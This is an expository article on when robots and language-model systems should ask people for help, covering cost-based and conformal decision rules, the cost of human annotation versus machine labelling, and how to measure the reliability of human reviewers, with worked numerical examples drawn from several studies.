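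Other design choices also affect the need to ask. If an undo button halves the penalty for a wrong repair from 10 to 5, the threshold in the formula drops from 0.59 to 0.24. Zhou and MacLellan recommend easy recovery for this reason, as a partial substitute for confirmations. Ten of the 12 participants used VAL's undo button, but people often noticed an error late and then had to undo the correct instructions they had given since.

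Storing an answer as a rule has the opposite effect. If a wrong goal costs 10 each time and the robot repeats it on ten evenings before anyone notices, the error costs 100 and the threshold rises to 0.91. The kitchen robot, which met 77.5% of its conditions without an instructor, would then be right to ask about goals that it should pursue without asking if the error happened only once. (This treats the robot's yes/no question as equivalent to one that gets the full answer, which it is only when the proposal is right.)

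The rule needs a good estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. Pathak and Krishna tested six small open vision-language models on simulated robot failures whose causes they had set, giving each model eight frames from the robot's camera. For grasp failures, none of the models beat always guessing the most common cause, which was right 40% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that it could not determine the cause.

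The models also did not adjust to the penalty for asking a question. The two just named were right about 32% of the time on grasp failures when forced to answer, so they should have asked at penalties of 1 and 3 and acted without asking at 6 and 10. Qwen and two of the other models asked every time at all four penalties. Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, whatever the penalty. In one version of the test, the prompt told each model to ask whenever it estimated its chance of being right as below the computed threshold. Cosmos-Reason2 then asked only 11% of the time, because it always reported complete confidence.

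Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring accuracy from outside, by staging failures of each kind before the robot goes into use, and building the threshold into the system. This means more work for the designer, who has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the surroundings change. Other evidence suggests that the problem is not confined to these six models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

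Lin and colleagues also show that well-calibrated confidence in each step does not give the probability that the whole task will succeed. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If the same misunderstanding causes all the errors, it could succeed 95% of the time. A designer deciding whether a system should ask before a long task has to measure success on whole tasks.

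The value of asking also depends on whether the model can interpret the reply. When the simulated person named the cause in the same terms as the model's answer options, asking raised the accuracy of the four models with usable data to between 70% and 81%. When Pathak and Krishna gave the same information indirectly, for example as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, but changed little for the other two models. If only half of all replies led to the right repair and 35% to a wrong one, the threshold at a price of 3 would fall from 0.59 to 0.24, so a robot that is right 32% of the time would do better not to ask. Offering a list of answers may therefore be worthwhile even if the person would rather answer freely, because it keeps the reply in terms the model can use.

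Sometimes the robot can get the answer without asking anyone. In these simulations, a small classifier could identify the cause of a grasp failure 99% of the time from the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper, but no image classifier did better than 55%. Given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models beat the 40% baseline for the first time. Qwen also needed the camera frames, and with them it reached 51%. If reading the sensors carries a penalty of 0.5, Qwen's expected penalty is about 6.4 when it reads them before acting and 7.8 when it acts at once. Asking a person would bring its total to 5.5 if the penalty for a question is 3, but to 8.5 if it is 6, so asking is the best choice at the lower penalty and reading the sensors is best at the higher one.

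### Execute, ask or refuse

Some instructions call for neither action nor a question. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal as a third option and sorts instructions into four conditions. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous (such as to put a bolt in a tray when the robot has three kinds of bolt), infeasible or unsafe. The operator gives a cost to each action in each condition:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
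|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system estimates the probability of each condition, uses these probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each action, and chooses the action with the lowest. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. Executing it has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0, asking costs 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.1, and refusing costs 0.90 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot asks. When an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it if it is more than 94.7% likely to be clear, refuses if it is less than 40% likely, and asks in between. When the instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the threshold for executing it is 83.3%. A single confidence threshold would make the robot as cautious about which bolt the user means as about whether a movement is dangerous.

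The operator can change the costs without retraining. Doubling the costs of asking lowers the 83.3% threshold to 71.4%, so the robot asks less. Raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot ask about more of the instructions it would otherwise have executed, but does not make it refuse more.

Reliable probabilities are harder to obtain. Derner had each model classify an instruction ten times and counted the votes, but the votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration items, depending on the model and its settings. The decision then depends mostly on how much probability the system reserves for conditions that received no votes. With the costs above, the robot executes an instruction after ten votes for "clear" only if it estimates at least an 89% chance that the instruction is clear. In two of the six configurations tested, the fitted probability was lower, so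 a robot that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. CATWAY therefore also asks the model to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and combines these ratings with the votes in a statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions.

The tests used text descriptions of scenes and small current models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, the average cost was 0.28 with CATWAY, compared with 0.83 when the model simply chose an action and 0.57 when the prompt also included the table of costs. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, though the simpler prompts also executed very few. It executed 72% of clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

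The improvement from stating the costs suggests that newer models respond somewhat to them, unlike those that Pathak and Krishna tested. A single well-written prompt may give a designer part of the benefit of CATWAY without the 11 model calls it makes per decision. In two unfamiliar robot settings, and again on a separate set of smart-home instructions, CATWAY had significantly lower costs than the prompt that stated them in only two of the six configurations.

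### Conformal prediction: asking when several answers remain plausible

Conformal prediction requires the designer to choose only how often the right answer should be among those the system considers, whereas rules that weigh the consequences of mistakes need a value for every kind of mistake. Ren and colleagues applied it to robot planning in 2023 in a system called KnowNo, which *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes and builds on. KnowNo treats each decision as a multiple-choice question, and the language model assigns a probability to every option. The planner keeps all the options above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

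The designers set the threshold using calibration cases for which they already have the right answer. Suppose there are 99 such cases and the designers want 90% coverage, meaning the right answer should be among the retained options at least 90% of the time.

1. For each case, they take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
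2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, rounding up when this is not a whole number.
3. If the 90th score is 0.88, the threshold is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, and the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

For a new mug, the model might give the cupboard 0.55, the dishwasher 0.30, the sink 0.10 and the bin 0.05. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks whether the mug goes in the cupboard or the dishwasher. For a carton of milk, the model might give the fridge 0.93, so the robot puts the milk there without asking.

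The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because it uses only their ranking. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 (slightly more if scores can tie), in which case the right answer is among the retained options. Coverage of 99% needs at least 99 calibration cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold depends entirely on the worst of them. With only 50, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the planner has to keep every option.

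Coverage of 90% is an average over cases and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage for a particular calibration set varies around that average with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of object, so the robot could be right about nearly every plate and wrong about a third of the jars.

Even with this guarantee, the robot can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone in 50 of 100 cases, and the right answer is missing from the retained options in ten of the 100. If all ten are among the 50, the robot is wrong in 20% of the cases where it acts alone. Coverage also doesn't account for the person's mistakes. If the robot asks in 40 cases and the person picks the wrong option in 5% of them, two more decisions are wrong. And if the right answer was never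 on the original list, changing the threshold can't recover it.

The guarantee depends most on new cases resembling those used for calibration. A threshold calibrated in 99 kitchens that keep mugs in cupboards carries no guarantee in a home that hangs them on hooks. Steps within a task are also not independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo and its successors therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability the right action had at any step, so the guarantee covers the complete plan.

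### Lowering the help rate

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a system is useful, because one that always asks for help can have perfect coverage. The help rate is the share of decisions on which the system asks a person. Wang and colleagues began with a small language model that had to choose among six actions in a grid world containing keys, balls and boxes. The model was often confident and wrong, so conformal prediction kept all six actions every time, which made both coverage and the help rate 100%.

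Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 example tasks reduced the help rate to 12.7% at a target coverage of 95%. *CoFineLLM* also trains the model to leave fewer plausible options. It periodically recalculates the threshold during training and adds a penalty when both the right action and the strongest wrong action are above it. The penalty doesn't apply when the right action is below the threshold, so the model first learns to find the right action and then to rule out the others.

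| Target coverage | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, *CoFineLLM* | Tasks finished without help, *CoFineLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The choice of target coverage affected the help rate more than the new training method did. Raising the target from 85% to 95% made the system ask for help nearly ten times as often. The last column matters more to a user who wants to leave the system unattended, because even a help rate of 9.7% per step left half of the tasks needing at least one answer. Wang and colleagues found that actual coverage was 98.7% when the target was 95%, so the system asked more often than the target required. On 80 tasks with different objects and a different layout, their method cut the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0% and kept coverage above the target.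 This result is encouraging, but the conformal guarantee does not cover such a change in objects and layout.

Yuan and colleagues improve the probabilities before calibration. Their robot arm considers several movements, predicts the result of each, and has a model compare descriptions of those results with the user's instruction. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, the model may give the right-hand hole a high probability. To address this, they have the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it evaluates the movements under each one. When the model simply reasoned step by step, the robot often asked the user nearly every time, but with this method it reached the target of 85% coverage while asking less often.

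If several options remain, the robot asks the user to clarify in words. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot cannot do the task as it stands, and it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control so that it can learn from the correction. Asking for remote control only in these cases reduced the physical help the robot needed. In a task that involved placing a cup in one of two bins, people intervened on 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken or typed clarification as a single step of intervention, which probably understates the time it takes to read and answer a question.

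Derner's experiments include a version of the conformal rule based on the ten votes, so they allow a rough comparison with the cost-based rule. On household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28 and the conformal rule's was 0.40, but the difference was significant in only two of the six configurations. The averages were almost identical in the unfamiliar robot settings, at 0.052 and 0.053, and the conformal rule's was slightly lower on the smart-home instructions, though not significantly. This measure favours CATWAY, which chooses its actions to minimise these same costs. A designer who cannot assign a cost to each mistake therefore has little reason, from Derner's results, to avoid the conformal rule, provided that someone checks how often it executes an unsafe instruction, since coverage counts every missed answer equally.

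## Having annotators check model output in bulk, and what it costs

An instructor can answer a few dozen questions about one kitchen, but a company that wants to load thousands of general facts into a robot before selling it has to hire annotators, because no householder would answer that many questions.

### Guidelines, pilots and repeat labels

People running an annotation project should first decide what the labels are for, because this determines how many annotators need to see each item. If the labels are used to train a classifier, some random mistakes do little harm, since the classifier learns from thousands of labels. If they are used to grade a system or approve a fact for permanent storage, each label matters more, so several people should judge the same item.

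In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, labelled 5,000 comments. The 3,800 comments for training classifiers got one label each, and the 1,200 for testing them got three or six each.

The next step is to write guidelines that define each label and explain what to do with borderline items. A pilot then shows whether people can apply them. The TikTok researchers first had ten annotators judge whether each comment in a small batch was anti-immigrant. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.175. The annotators disagreed about where criticism of immigration policy became hostility towards immigrants. The researchers therefore replaced the question with two, asking whether the comment referred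 to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. With the new questions and a new group of annotators, agreement rose to a moderate level.

Guidelines also need rules for awkward cases. *AutoPKG* (Hongwimol, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a database of product attributes for Lazada, an online marketplace. The annotators judge meaning, not spelling, so they accept both "Gray" and "Grey", but they reject sales talk such as "High Quality". If a product's title and specifications conflict, they mark the attribute as incorrect unless the evidence clearly favours one of them. If the listing doesn't contain enough evidence, they reject the entry instead of guessing. This last rule produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances, which makes sense because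 accepted errors stay in the database.

Before the main work, Hakimi and colleagues gave eight recruits a 50-item test that included attention checks, which are items with instructions to select particular answers. They dropped two recruits. One had failed a third of the attention checks, and the other had passed them but rarely agreed with anyone on whether a comment was negative.

The simplest way to settle disagreements between annotators is a majority vote. If three annotators each make mistakes on 10% of items, independently of one another, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so the improvement is usually smaller. An expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the majority on 96% of comments where the crowd was unanimous and 72% where it was split. A project could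 therefore accept unanimous answers and pay an expert to settle only the split ones, which made up about a third of the 1,200 test comments.

### Training a filter on a sample of judgements

If a model has written millions of statements, annotators can judge a sample, and a program can learn from their judgements to screen the rest. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* with everyday knowledge about people, for example that someone who starts running gets in shape. They had GPT-3 write 165,000 events, then ten inferences per event of each of seven kinds, including what the person wants next and what might prevent the event. Removing duplicates left about 6.5 million statements.

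Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 10,000 randomly chosen statements, with one worker per statement. They could answer that a statement was always or often true, was sometimes true, was never true, or made no sense, or that they could not judge it. West and colleagues counted the first two answers as acceptance. They used 8,000 of the labels to train a critic, a small language model that predicts whether a worker would accept a statement, and kept the other 2,000 for tuning and testing it.

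They then measured quality on a separate sample, with three workers judging each statement:

| | Statements | Accepted by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier collection written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, mild filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The critic removed contradictions, such as the claim that a man who cannot find his shirt is wearing a shirt as a result. By these figures, however, the strict filter also removed about 2.7 million acceptable statements along with 1.3 million others. This loss was tolerable because GPT-3 could always write more. Filtering also improved the smaller model that West and colleagues trained on the statements. Workers accepted 87.5% of its answers when it was trained on the strictly filtered statements, compared with 78.4% when it was trained on the unfiltered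 ones. GPT-3 itself scored 73.3% on the same test.

Generating the statements cost about $6,000, while West and colleagues estimate that the human-written collection cost about $40,000. They do not give a total for the 10,000 labels, but they paid $0.17 per task, so the labels cost at most $1,700 before platform fees. If each task contained five statements, as their form seems to show, the labels cost about $340.

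A smaller sample might have been enough. The researchers also trained critics on statements from two weaker models, using 1,400 labels for each model. Keeping the best 30% of statements raised accuracy from 72% to 88% for one model and from 65% to 92% for the other, although these results are based on only about 90 test statements per model.

A critic of this kind reproduces the judgement of a typical annotator. It could reject a robot's proposals that nobody would want, such as keeping milk in the oven, but it could not learn one household's preferences.

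### Turning answers into worked examples

People can also write answers that go straight into the model's prompt. The models of 2023 did better on reasoning questions if the prompt began with a few examples solved step by step. Researchers often chose these examples at random or made them up. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, looked for the questions that were most worth a person's time:

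1. They took up to 1,000 questions and had the model answer each one ten times.
2. They scored each question by how much the answers varied. The simplest score is the number of different answers divided by ten, so seven different answers score 0.7.
3. A person wrote out the reasoning and the correct answer for the four to eight questions with the highest scores.
4. These worked examples went at the start of the prompt for every later question.

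The simple score counts different answers, so it treats a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split as equal. Entropy, the other score Diao and colleagues mainly used, distinguishes them. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies that gave each answer, and it comes to 0.33 for the first split and 0.69 for the second. They also tried asking the model how confident it was, but this worked badly because the model was overconfident.

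The best comparison is with random questions that the same person annotated in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 78.6% with random examples and 82.2% with examples chosen by the simple score. Averaged over eight sets of questions, accuracy was 79.4% with random examples, 80.9% with examples chosen by the simple score, and 81.6% with examples chosen by entropy. The gains were modest, but they required no extra human work, only 10,000 more replies from the model.

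The annotator was one of the researchers, so the study does not show how well hired annotators would do. The quality of the written solutions made some difference, since accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0% when Diao and colleagues replaced their own solutions with the ones supplied with GSM8K.

Current models can solve school problems without such examples. The method is now more likely to help with rules that a model could not have learned in training, such as a project's own definition of hostility. A team could have the model label each of 1,000 comments ten times. The team could then write explanations for the few comments whose labels varied most. This would not reveal a rule that the model misapplies the same way every time.

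### Vouching for a machine-built resource

Hongwimol and colleagues built a database of product facts, such as that a certain desktop computer has 16GB of memory. Language models generate candidate product types, attribute names and values from product listings, and another model selects which of these to add, merge or discard. In-house annotators judged samples of each kind of entry, making 4,000 judgements on product types, 4,000 on attribute names and 9,040 on values.

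For most of the models, the annotators accepted about 95% of the proposed product types. They also accepted between 79% and 96% of the attribute names from the five best models. Values were much less accurate. Only 48% of the values recorded by the model with the best overall score on values were correct, compared with 69% for the most cautious model. Checking a single sample that mixed product types, attribute names and values would have hidden this difference in accuracy.

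The researchers also wanted to test the system on three public datasets, which would have meant labelling more than 100,000 products. They had a large Qwen model produce the reference labels instead, and people independently labelled a random 1,000 items. The people and the model gave the same answer on 86.7% of these, with a kappa of 0.83. Hongwimol and colleagues say using the model saved about 2,560 annotator-hours, but they don't show the calculation. That is about 88 seconds for each of the roughly 104,500 products, which is plausible if one person would otherwise have labelled each product once.

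The 1,000 items are evidence that the model's labels can be used to score systems, but they do not directly measure the accuracy of the database. The people and the model disagreed on about one item in eight, so a small difference between two systems' scores could come from errors in the model's labels. This is a particular concern because one of the compared systems used another Qwen model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the labeling model.

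### Human and machine labels on the same task

Hakimi and colleagues compared the cost and usefulness of human and machine labels more directly. They used a Llama model to pick out 25,974 comments about immigration from about 278,000 TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28, or about $0.001 each, using the same guidelines and two questions as the crowdworkers. The human labels cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or $0.083 each.

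The researchers then used the labels to train small classifiers to detect anti-immigrant comments, training each of four existing language models ten times. They tested the classifiers against human majority labels and scored them by macro-F1. For one class of comment, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the classifier's detections that are right and R is the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over anti-immigrant and other comments, so a classifier cannot score well by ignoring the anti-immigrant ones, which are rarer.

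| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| About 25,000 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| About 25,000 Qwen3.5 | $73 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

(Qwen3.5 ran on the researchers' own hardware, and $73 is what renting it would have cost.)

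GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of crowdworker labels, or better. With the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers beat the versions trained on human labels, and one did worse. The full set of Qwen labels gave results close to those from the smaller human set.

Classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on GPT-5.2's labels both produced about 2.1 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, compared with 3.2 for those trained on Qwen's. Classifiers trained on machine labels were more often confident when they were wrong. They were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen's, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only uncertain cases would never see these confident errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen also labelled comments about border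 control as hostile about 50 percentage points more often than people did, though there were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much.

GPT-5.2's answers, like people's, depended on the form of the question. It labelled 30% of the comments as anti-immigrant when asked the single question and 22% when asked the two questions. It agreed with the human majority on 77% of the test comments with one question and 84% with two.

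Hakimi and colleagues also tested whether choosing comments carefully could reduce the number of human labels needed. Starting from 30 labelled comments, they added 50 at a time until they had 530, using four methods for picking the most informative ones. None reliably did better than picking at random. They suggest that choosing mattered less because the Llama model had already removed irrelevant comments. Diao and colleagues did find a benefit, but they were choosing no more than eight examples.

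The price of $0.083 per human label is an average that includes the repeat labels on the test comments. The six annotators made about 8,150 judgements in total, at about $0.051 each. At that price, the 3,800 training labels cost $194, not $316, and the 1,200 test comments cost $222. A team that trains on machine labels still needs those test comments to find out whether its classifier works. Including $6 for the Llama filter, the whole project costs about $422 with human training labels and $256 with GPT-5.2's, a saving of 39%. The saving grows with the training set, since the test set can stay the same size.

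The study covers one subject in one language, and all its scores depend on the opinions of six people. But the task was hard for a model, because it depended on cultural knowledge and the human annotators often disagreed with each other. Machine labeling also spares people from reading thousands of hostile comments, which was one reason the researchers tested it.

### What annotators are paid

Annotators' time can be measured in money, whereas Kirk and colleagues had to estimate the kitchen instructor's effort by counting words. Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour, about $12, the rate recommended by Prolific, the platform they used to hire annotators. Prolific added a fee of one third, bringing the cost to about $16 an hour. West and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour in 2021.

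The budget for the TikTok study allowed 24 seconds per comment in the qualification test, 18 in the pilot and a little under 10 in the main round. The comments were short, typically 13 words, and annotators get faster with practice. If the work took longer than planned, annotators earned less per hour.

People with professional skills earn more. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which lists vacancies for people who write or judge training data, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. For software evaluation, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60 and a typical range of $35 to $140. Rates can vary widely within a field. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering $24 and another $300. Listings for civil rights attorneys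 went as high as $400, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. Actual earnings may differ from these advertised rates, and AITraining.jobs can earn a commission when someone signs up through its links.

High hourly pay does not guarantee a steady income. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them") describes a writer who clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more but closed the page because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor, a company that sells training data, and got work there. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The project stopped without warning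 two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in pay, before the review and the company's margin.

### The cost of one checked item

An hourly rate does not show what a checked item costs, because most projects also pay for repeat labels, adjudication and preparation. A simple formula includes all of these:

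cost per item = r × w × t + d × v × s + G / N

Here r is the number of annotators who judge each item, w is the hourly cost of an annotator, including platform fees, and t is the number of hours one judgement takes. A share d of the items needs an adjudicator, who costs v per hour and takes s hours per decision. G is the fixed cost of writing the guidelines, running the pilot and testing recruits, and N is the number of items.

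The table applies the formula to two imaginary projects. In one, crowdworkers judge short comments like those in the TikTok study, and a specialist paid $45 an hour settles split votes. In the other, software engineers, paid the median advertised rate of $60 an hour, check model-written code, and an engineer paid $140 an hour settles their disagreements. Both examples add a fee of one third to all pay. The times, shares and numbers of items are assumptions, though the crowd's pace and share of split votes are close to those in the TikTok study.

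| | Crowd, 5,000 comments | Experts, 500 pieces of code |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 3 × $16 × 12 seconds = $0.16 | 2 × $80 × 15 minutes = $40.00 |
| Adjudication | 1/3 × $60 × 30 seconds = $0.17 | 1/5 × $187 × 20 minutes = $12.44 |
| Guidelines, pilot and tests | 20 hours × $60 / 5,000 = $0.24 | 40 hours × $80 / 500 = $6.40 |
| Cost per item | $0.57 | $58.84 |
| Whole project | about $2,800 | about $29,400 |

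In the crowd project, the judgements account for less than a third of the cost. Paying the crowdworkers 10% less would save under two cents per item, whereas labelling 50,000 comments with the same guidelines would lower the cost per item from $0.57 to $0.35. The $0.57 is much higher than Hakimi and colleagues' $0.083 because their figure leaves out the cost of designing the study and includes no adjudicator.

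In the expert project, the judgements account for about two thirds of the cost, so the cost depends most on the number of engineers per item. Using one engineer and no adjudicator lowers it to $26.40, but nobody would notice that engineer's mistakes.

The cost of catching an error also depends on how common errors are. If 30% of the proposals are wrong and annotators catch 90% of those, the crowd project pays about $2.10 for each error caught and the expert project about $218. If a better model gets only 3% wrong, those costs rise to about $21 and $2,180. A household would be unlikely to pay $21 to stop a robot from putting one mug in the wrong cupboard, but a manufacturer might if ten thousand robots would otherwise make the same mistake.

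## Measuring how reliable the human check is

The last cost estimates assumed that annotators catch 90% of wrong proposals. A project should measure this rate before relying on it, because annotators can cost just as much when they catch almost nothing.

### What a check achieves

The quality of what a system stores depends on the share p of proposals that are right, the probability s that a reviewer accepts a right one, and the probability r that a reviewer rejects a wrong one. Of all proposals, reviewers pass a share ps that is right and a share (1 − p)(1 − r) that is wrong. The share right after review is therefore

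ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Suppose 70% of proposals are right and reviewers accept 95% of those. If they also reject 80% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proposals that are right is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.060) = 0.92. If they reject only 20% of the wrong ones, the share is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.240) = 0.73, three percentage points higher than before review.

| Wrong proposals rejected (r) | Acceptance rate, if 70% are right | Right after review, if 70% were right before | Right after review, if 95% were right before |
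|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| 20% | 91% | 73% | 96% |
| 5% | 95% | 70% | 95% |

In the last row, reviewers accept 95% of everything, as a user of a coding agent might out of habit, and the review changes nothing. The acceptance rate rises as the reviewers get worse. A team whose acceptance rate climbs from 73% to 91% can't tell from this figure alone whether the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

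The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Review multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by s / (1 − r), which is 4.75 when r is 80% and 1.19 when r is 20%. If two reviewers with an r of 80% both had to accept a proposal, and their mistakes were independent, the odds would be multiplied by 4.75 twice, and the share of accepted proposals that are right would go from 70% to 98%. The pair would also reject about 10% of the right proposals. Shared mistakes would make the gain smaller, as they do in a majority vote.

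The most direct way to estimate r is to plant wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. In the example above, that interval means the share that is correct after review could be from 88% to 96%. Planting correct proposals gives an estimate of s in the same way.

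Reliability is harder to measure with an instructor, because nobody else knows where the household keeps its crackers, for example. To test the instructor, a robot could occasionally repeat a proposal that the same person rejected a week earlier. But if the robot needs only 51 answers for a kitchen, 50 test questions would be too many, so a manufacturer would have to ask a few in each of many homes and combine the results.

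### Agreement and kappa

Most projects measure agreement between reviewers instead, since this needs no known answers. Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who accept most proposals will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers give the same answer on 85% of proposals, and each accepts 80% of them. By chance alone, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.70 if each reviewer accepted half of the proposals and 0.17 if each accepted 90%. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rates.

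Agreement can be low even when the reviewers have the source in front of them. In *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, Work, Bentley and Schlegel had three reviewers check 72 pieces of data that a language model had taken from the abstracts of epidemiology papers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several reviewers and corrects for chance, was only 0.204. The reviewers disagreed most about descriptions of the study population, probably because they differed on how much a description should include. The sample was small, and if most of the extractions were right, the correction for chance would account for part of the low figure.

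Kappa also does not measure accuracy. Two reviewers who have learned the same wrong rule can have a kappa of 1. Two good reviewers, each with s at 95% and r at 80%, would agree on 84% of proposals and have a kappa of only 0.59 if 70% of the proposals are right and the reviewers make mistakes independently.

Some disagreement is a real difference of opinion. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) studies short texts that the language-learning company Duolingo assigns to characters in its app. Annotators mark what each text reveals about the speaker, such as being female, elderly or vegetarian. When the researchers revised the guidelines and had a sample labelled again, kappa between the old and new gender labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Much of the difficulty with gender was in deciding whether to infer it from a mention of the speaker's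 partner. Many people would assume that the speaker of "my wife is smart" is male, but the new guidelines do not allow that assumption.

Asking reviewers for their reasons, as Work and colleagues did for every disagreement, helps to separate slips from differences in interpretation or preference. A majority vote can correct a slip. If reviewers read an instruction differently, the project needs to rewrite it. If they want different things, a household robot should store a separate answer for each person.

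### Anchoring on a suggested answer

Anchoring occurs when seeing a suggested answer influences a person's judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

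In the unaided group, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Aided annotators were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they were no faster, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group. Some of the extra time may have gone on rating the suggestions, which only the aided groups had to do.

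The suggestions also made annotators agree with one another more. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A manager who saw only the higher agreement might conclude that the guidelines were working well. GPT-4's average F1 also rose, from 0.47 against the unaided majority to 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its labels were the same both times. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, which could change what a health department concluded from the conversations.

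If a model has influenced the labels, a project cannot use them to measure how good that model is. The aided labels in the experiment were not necessarily worse, since the themes are open to interpretation and some suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked.

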